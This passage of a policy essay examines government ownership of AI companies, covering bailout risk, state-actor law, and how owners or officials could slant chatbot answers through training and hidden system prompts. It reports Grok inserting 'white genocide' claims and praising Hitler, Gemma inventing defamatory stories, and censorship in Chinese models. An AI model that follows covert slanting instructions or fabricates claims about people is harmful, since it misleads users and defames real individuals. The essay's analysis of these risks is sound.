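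The damage a failure could do to everyone else would be a much stronger reason for a rescue. Madhani and Rugaber (2026) report in *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* that the biggest technology companies have spent roughly $800 billion on data centers this year. They cite a projection that AI investment could total $10.3 trillion from 2025 through 2032, equal to 3.6% of the economy.

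Much of this money is borrowed, and the losses could reach the public indirectly. *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* (Dayen, 2026) describes one route. Private credit companies, which lend outside the banking system, own many AI-related assets. Their parent companies often own life insurers that hold risky loans. If an insurer fails, a state guaranty fund pays its policyholders. Other insurers pay into these funds, but many states let them recover the cost through lower taxes. Taxpayers could therefore pay for bad AI loans without Congress voting for a bailout.

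### The argument over an AI backstop

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, endorsed a federal "backstop," in which the government would guarantee some of the company's debt to help it borrow. Quartz reported that she withdrew the endorsement within a day. Officials said the idea was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025). David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, promised there would be no federal bailout because the country had at least five major developers and "if one fails, others will take its place." Altman also said OpenAI would not need or seek one.

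Sacks's answer works if one company fails because of its own mistakes, but less well if they all lose their funding at once. Senator Elizabeth Warren raised this danger in a January 2026 letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, warning that AI companies were borrowing "staggering sums" in complex and opaque markets (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). A few days later Warren (2026) asked Altman for assurances that OpenAI would not seek an open-ended bailout, noting that it had reportedly committed to more than $1 trillion in spending without yet making a profit.

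Warren also shares Bloomberg's view that a government stake would make a bailout more likely. Quartz, reporting her concerns, wrote that a stake that looks like a dividend program in a boom could look like a "taxpayer-funded backstop in a bust".

An episode at Nvidia in November 2026 showed how far the White House would go to support AI stocks without a government stake. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned on November 12 over extramarital affairs, one of them with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. AI stocks fell sharply. Trump, with help from Vance, Lutnick and Bessent, pressed the board to reinstate Huang, which it did on November 23. Nvidia's shares rose more than 30%, according to *It's still Trump's stock market* (Peck, 2026), and the S&P 500 gained 4.7% that day. *Trump says he averted 'market collapse' by pressing Nvidia to reinstate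 Huang* (Casiano and Sorace, 2026) reported Trump's later claim that he had prevented a "market collapse".

Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) presented this as the first government bailout of the AI industry. "Bailout" is a stretch because the government spent no money, but the episode suggests that a falling stock market can influence a president as much as a government shareholding would. Trump also had a personal interest. Madhani and Rugaber reported that he held between $12.5 million and $58 million in Nvidia stock at the end of 2025, though the White House says outside managers control his investments.

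The government might take a stake in Nvidia next. Primack (2026) raised the possibility on December 2 in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, and CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* also raised it. If that happened, the government would have supported the company before becoming a shareholder, as it did with AIG and General Motors.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wants Congress to rule out a rescue before a crisis begins. In *No AI company is too big to fail*, Schiff (2026) wrote that the sector lost $500 billion in value in the first six days of the Nvidia scandal. He also said AI already makes up 3.6% of the economy, but he seems to have misread the projection that Madhani and Rugaber cite, which is about investment through 2032.

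Congress could also support the industry through ordinary legislation. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) argue in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* that a bipartisan bill on construction permits is full of "giveaways to the AI sector". Congress could pass such a bill whether or not the government owned any AI stock.

### Sanders's answer on losses

Sanders says the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses, but his bill would make the public the companies' largest shareholder. If AI stocks fell by half, a 5% payout from his fund would drop from about $1,030 to $515 per person.

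However, the government usually bails out companies to protect lenders, employees and the wider economy. Sanders opposes those bailouts too. During the Nvidia episode he said, "If AI companies fail, Big Tech oligarchs must bail them out, not taxpayers." But his bill's ban on rescues applies only to the fund.

Congress could write a broader ban. After the AIG rescue, it required the Federal Reserve to make any emergency loans available to a wide group of borrowers instead of a single company. But a later Congress can repeal any such law, and would be most tempted to do so in a crash. Bloomberg's plan to keep the government from owning shares would not stop Congress from rescuing the companies either.

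## Government influence on what AI systems say

In his closing paragraphs, Bloomberg turns from the economy to his fear that politics will "infect AI output". A bad investment or a bailout would cost taxpayers money, but a government that could edit ChatGPT's answers could change what millions of people believe about the government, including just before an election.

### How an owner could slant a chatbot

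People increasingly ask chatbots about news, history and law, and they usually get a single answer instead of a list of sources to compare. The company behind the chatbot can shape that answer by choosing the text the model learns from. It then trains the model further by scoring its trial answers, so a change in the scoring rules changes how the model handles politics. The company also writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. Most users never see these instructions, and an employee can change them in minutes.

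If a president wanted chatbots to describe tariffs more favorably, the company could instruct its model to present the benefits first and call the costs disputed. An answer could then mislead even though every sentence in it might be defensible. Critics would struggle to prove this because the model words each answer differently.

There is some evidence that users miss this kind of slant. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant set to favor one side. Those people argued that side more often and leaned toward it in a survey afterward. Most didn't notice the assistant's bias. But few people hold firm views on that question, and the researchers measured opinions soon after the writing task.

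How many shares a government would need depends on what it wants to do.

| Step | Who can do it | Government shares needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a company to change an answer | Any official | None |
| Put one sympathetic person on the board | A shareholder with enough votes, or with a contract granting a seat | 5% is rarely enough without a contract |
| Order a change in how the model answers political questions | The chief executive, or a majority of the directors | About half the votes |
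| Leave users with no unslanted rival | The boards of all the leading companies | About half the votes in each |

OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake would give the government little formal power over what the company's models say. Sanders's bill could give a federal commission enough votes for every step needed to change what AI systems say, although employees could still leak the instructions and people could use foreign models.

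The R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* (2026) argues that even minority ownership is a form of control. In the institute's *Statement on the Trump administration’s proposed stake in OpenAI*, Adam Thierer said that shares give politicians "more leverage" over what models produce. That is probably true, since managers listen to a shareholder who also regulates them. But most of that leverage would come from regulating the companies, which the government already does.

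Bloomberg also mentions surveillance. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, ask whether a stake could become a new "data broker loophole", a way for agencies to get personal data they couldn't otherwise obtain. A 5% shareholder has no right to read customers' conversations, but directors chosen by the government could more easily change the company's policy on sharing them.

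### Which free speech groups object

Bloomberg writes that "free speech activists" are warning about government ownership, but he doesn't name any. He may have meant Greg Lukianoff, who runs the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a civil liberties group. In a passage that the R Street Institute quoted in June, Lukianoff warned that the government could "dominate and distort the production of knowledge itself". Bloomberg's phrase "distorting AI outputs — information, data, and knowledge itself" is very similar.

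Lukianoff was describing "a government monopoly on advanced AI", or a few companies that the government had empowered. A 5% stake in one company with several strong competitors is very different from that. Sanders's bill is closer, since it would cover all of those companies.

The strongest statements about ownership itself come from groups that favor free markets. NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, said, "When the state controls the labs, it controls the outputs." That is nearly true by definition, but it doesn't show that a small stake gives the state control. NetChoice's *The Siren Song of AI Nationalization* calls any government stake a "backdoor remote control". Truth on the Market's *Don’t Put the Government on the Cap Table* describes the plan as industrial policy "strapped to a First Amendment tripwire". Huddleston and DeHaven of the Cato Institute are more careful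 and are particularly concerned about a stake as large as the one Sanders wants.

Civil liberties groups have also opposed government pressure that doesn't involve owning shares. In June, FIRE (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Cato and two other groups filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Department of War. According to Huddleston and DeHaven, the government had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because it refused to change its product to meet the Pentagon's demands. Noble and McSherry (2026), in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, call the Pentagon's actions unconstitutional.

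### When a company counts as part of the government

The First Amendment limits the government, not private companies, so OpenAI can make its chatbot as partisan as it likes unless a court treats the company as a state actor.

The leading case on government corporations is *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995). Michael Lebron, an artist, had arranged to put up a huge display in New York's Penn Station that attacked the Coors brewing family's politics. Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, refused it because it was political. Amtrak argued that it was a private company, and the law that created it said so too. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that Amtrak was part of the government for First Amendment purposes, because three conditions held:

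1. The government had created the corporation by a special law.
2. It had done so to pursue governmental goals.
3. It had kept permanent authority to appoint a majority of the directors.

A 5% stake in OpenAI wouldn't come close. Private founders created the company, and the government would choose few of its directors, if any.

Sanders's bill is a harder case. The commission's directors would pursue public goals such as worker safety, which resembles the second condition. The third is arguable, since half the votes wouldn't guarantee a majority of the board. The first is the biggest obstacle, because Congress didn't create OpenAI or Anthropic. A court that followed *Lebron* literally would probably treat them as private. But the Supreme Court has also used looser tests. In *Brentwood Academy* (2001), it treated a nominally private school sports association as a state actor because public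 schools and officials were deeply involved in running it.

How long the government intends to keep control also matters to whether a company counts as a state actor. A federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that Fannie Mae had not become a state actor after the 2008 rescue, because the government's control was meant to be temporary. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, describes the federal government's current stakes in 40 companies as bids for control "without an exit strategy". Sanders's fund has no planned exit either, so it would look more permanent than a rescue.

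Even a ruling that OpenAI was a state actor might not prevent propaganda. It would stop the company from banning users for criticizing the president, but the First Amendment doesn't require the government to be neutral when it speaks for itself. In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), the Supreme Court let a city display one group's monument in a park and refuse another's, because permanent monuments there were the city's own message. If a court viewed a chatbot's answers the same way, the government could fill them with its opinions, and the company would lose much of its own right to resist.

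### When pressure on a private company is illegal

A different rule applies when officials pressure a private company. After a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's. According to the National Rifle Association, she offered to overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticize speech and try to persuade, but they may not coerce a private company into punishing or suppressing it. Judges consider the official's tone, any power the official has over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

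Government shares would make it harder to tell persuasion from coercion. Shareholders often tell managers what they want. If a Treasury official asked OpenAI to soften its answers about the president, the official could call the request an investor's advice. Judges could still find coercion, because the government also decides on OpenAI's contracts and export licenses. Under Sanders's bill, officials might not have to threaten anyone, since the government's directors could vote for the change.

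Someone also has to bring the case, and a board chosen mostly by the government would be unlikely to do so. Users could try, but in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Supreme Court rejected a suit by people who said federal officials had pushed social media companies to remove posts, because they couldn't tie their own injuries closely enough to the officials' actions. Even a plaintiff who wins may gain little. In 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from the NRA's claim for damages.

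All of this assumes that the Constitution protects a chatbot's answers, which the Supreme Court hasn't decided. Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* that it does, and that most of the rules now under discussion for AI output would fail in court. But the Civitas Institute notes that Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, has questioned whether decisions made by AI count as protected expression when even the programmers can't explain them. If Alito's doubts prevailed, officials wouldn't need threats or shares to influence chatbots, because they could order companies to change the answers, as FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* points out.

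### What state ownership does to newspapers and television

No democratic government has owned half of a leading AI company, so the nearest evidence comes from older media. In *Who Owns the Media?* (2003), Simeon Djankov, Andrei Shleifer and two colleagues traced the owners of the five largest newspapers and five largest television stations in each of 97 countries. On average, the state controlled about 29% of the newspapers and 60% of the television stations.

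Countries where the state owned more of the press had less press freedom, weaker political rights and more corruption. The pattern remained after the economists adjusted for income, how autocratic the government was, and how much of the rest of the economy the state owned. It was weaker for television, which many free countries in Western Europe had long run as a public service.

The study supports Bloomberg's fear about a controlling stake. It doesn't cover a 5% stake, because the economists looked at who controlled each outlet. A government that wants to silence critics may also buy newspapers, jail reporters and write strict press laws all at once, and statistical adjustments can't fully separate the effect of ownership from the effects of the other measures.

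### Censorship in Chinese models

Chinese AI companies are the best-known case of a government shaping what chatbots say. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's refused 32%, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models did reply, they gave shorter answers and made more mistakes. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist.

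Pan and Xu asked the questions in both Chinese and English. The language made less difference than the model's country of origin, which suggests that the companies restricted their models on purpose and didn't merely train them on censored text.

State ownership doesn't explain these results. DeepSeek belongs to its founder and his hedge fund, and Baidu's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong. But private companies that want to operate in China have little choice but to follow its regulations, which require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, a company has to test its model on at least 500 questions it should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of them.

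China sometimes takes shares in companies as well as using these powers. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to name one of its three directors. This is the best support for R Street's view that the size of a stake hardly matters. But the board seat came from the terms of the deal, as with a golden share, and Beijing could already censor ByteDance's products by law.

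Governments can also influence models they neither own nor regulate. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues found that about 1.6% of the Chinese-language documents in a widely used training dataset closely matched material the Chinese state had scripted or coordinated. When they trained an open-weight model further on such material, its answers about China's leaders and institutions became more favorable. Commercial models also gave more favorable answers to questions in Chinese than to the same questions in English. Across many countries, models gave more favorable answers about governments in the languages of places with less press freedom.

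Beijing influenced American chatbots through its ownership and control of the news media, without buying a share in the companies that make them.

### Influence without any shares

The strongest objection to Bloomberg's Orwell argument is that Washington can already influence what AI systems say through its purchasing rules. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the "dogmas" that models should not favor. A company that breaks these terms can lose its contract and have to pay for shutting the system down.

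The order applies only to what the government buys, and companies can meet some of its requirements by disclosing their system prompts and test results. But a company that sells the same model to everyone may find it cheapest to change it for everyone. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether the order changed the answers ordinary users get. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, who compared free speech protections for AI in six jurisdictions, credit light regulation for America's open environment but warn that the "anti-woke" agenda threatens it.

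Other officials have targeted particular answers:

- In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, threatened to investigate OpenAI after ChatGPT ranked Trump lowest among recent presidents on antisemitism. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* reported that he also demanded "all documents" about suppressing material to produce a curated response, which could cover nearly everything about how a company trains a model. FIRE notes that Bailey had represented Missouri in *Murthy*, where he argued that federal officials broke the First Amendment by leaning on social media companies.
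- Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, told a Google executive to "shut it down" after the company's Gemma model invented defamatory stories about her. According to Mchangama, in *Don’t Jawbone AI Companies*, Google disabled consumer access to Gemma the next day. Google had a good reason to act, since the stories were false, but one senator's complaint took a whole model away from consumers.
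- The Federal Trade Commission has proposed a statement on when AI output could count as deceiving consumers. ICLE, a law and economics research center, told the commission that the First Amendment limits how far it can use that power.

Londono (2026) argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected speech at risk. Keeping the government from owning shares would leave that power in place.

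A government stake could still add to this influence, because pressure through ownership is less visible. Trump published his order and Bailey put his threat in a letter, so the companies and the public could object, but a shareholder's request might never become public. FIRE has drafted a bill that would require federal officials to disclose their communications with services such as chatbots about moderating content. The bill would help whether or not the government owned shares, though Congress might need to specify that it also covers government-appointed directors.

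### Public broadcasters and private owners

Public money doesn't always bring political control. The British government appoints the chair and four other members of the BBC's 14-person board, but the BBC's charter protects its editorial independence. The BBC used that independence in 2003 to broadcast a report that the government had exaggerated the evidence about Iraq's weapons. The BBC's chairman and director-general both resigned the next year, after an official inquiry criticized the report.

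In *Explaining the De Facto Independence of Public Broadcasters* (2010), Chris Hanretty compared the political independence of 36 broadcasters, using signs of interference such as how often their leaders lost their jobs after a change of government. Broadcasters with stronger legal protection were more independent. Congress could write similar protections for a government stake in an AI company, such as a ban on federal appointees taking part in any decision about how a model answers political questions.

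American public broadcasting shows the limits of legal protection. A 1967 law forbids federal officials to control programs on public radio and television. Trump accused NPR and PBS of bias, and in July 2025 Congress canceled about $1.1 billion in funding for public broadcasting. The law kept the government from editing the news but did not protect the broadcasters' funding. An AI company would be less exposed to funding cuts if the government owned its shares without funding it.

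Private owners can slant a chatbot too. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt. Two months later, Grok praised Hitler after xAI instructed it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Users caught both problems quickly because the answers were crude, and a subtler change could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

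An owner can affect news coverage without giving an order. When Bloomberg ran for president in 2019, his own news organization, Bloomberg News, announced that it would not investigate him or his Democratic rivals but would continue to investigate the Trump administration. Readers at least knew about the policy and could get the missing stories elsewhere.

According to Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), the most urgent risk from AI is the concentration of power among "tech oligarchs". Wilkins and Tucker want public directors partly as a check on such people. A public director at xAI might have asked who could edit Grok's instructions. Even one public director on a board could do some good without having the power to dictate anything.

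The danger grows as more companies share an owner. People who distrusted Grok could switch to ChatGPT or Claude, whose makers had different owners. They could still switch if the government held 5% of OpenAI, but under Sanders's bill a president who gained control of the commission could slant every large American company's chatbot at once.
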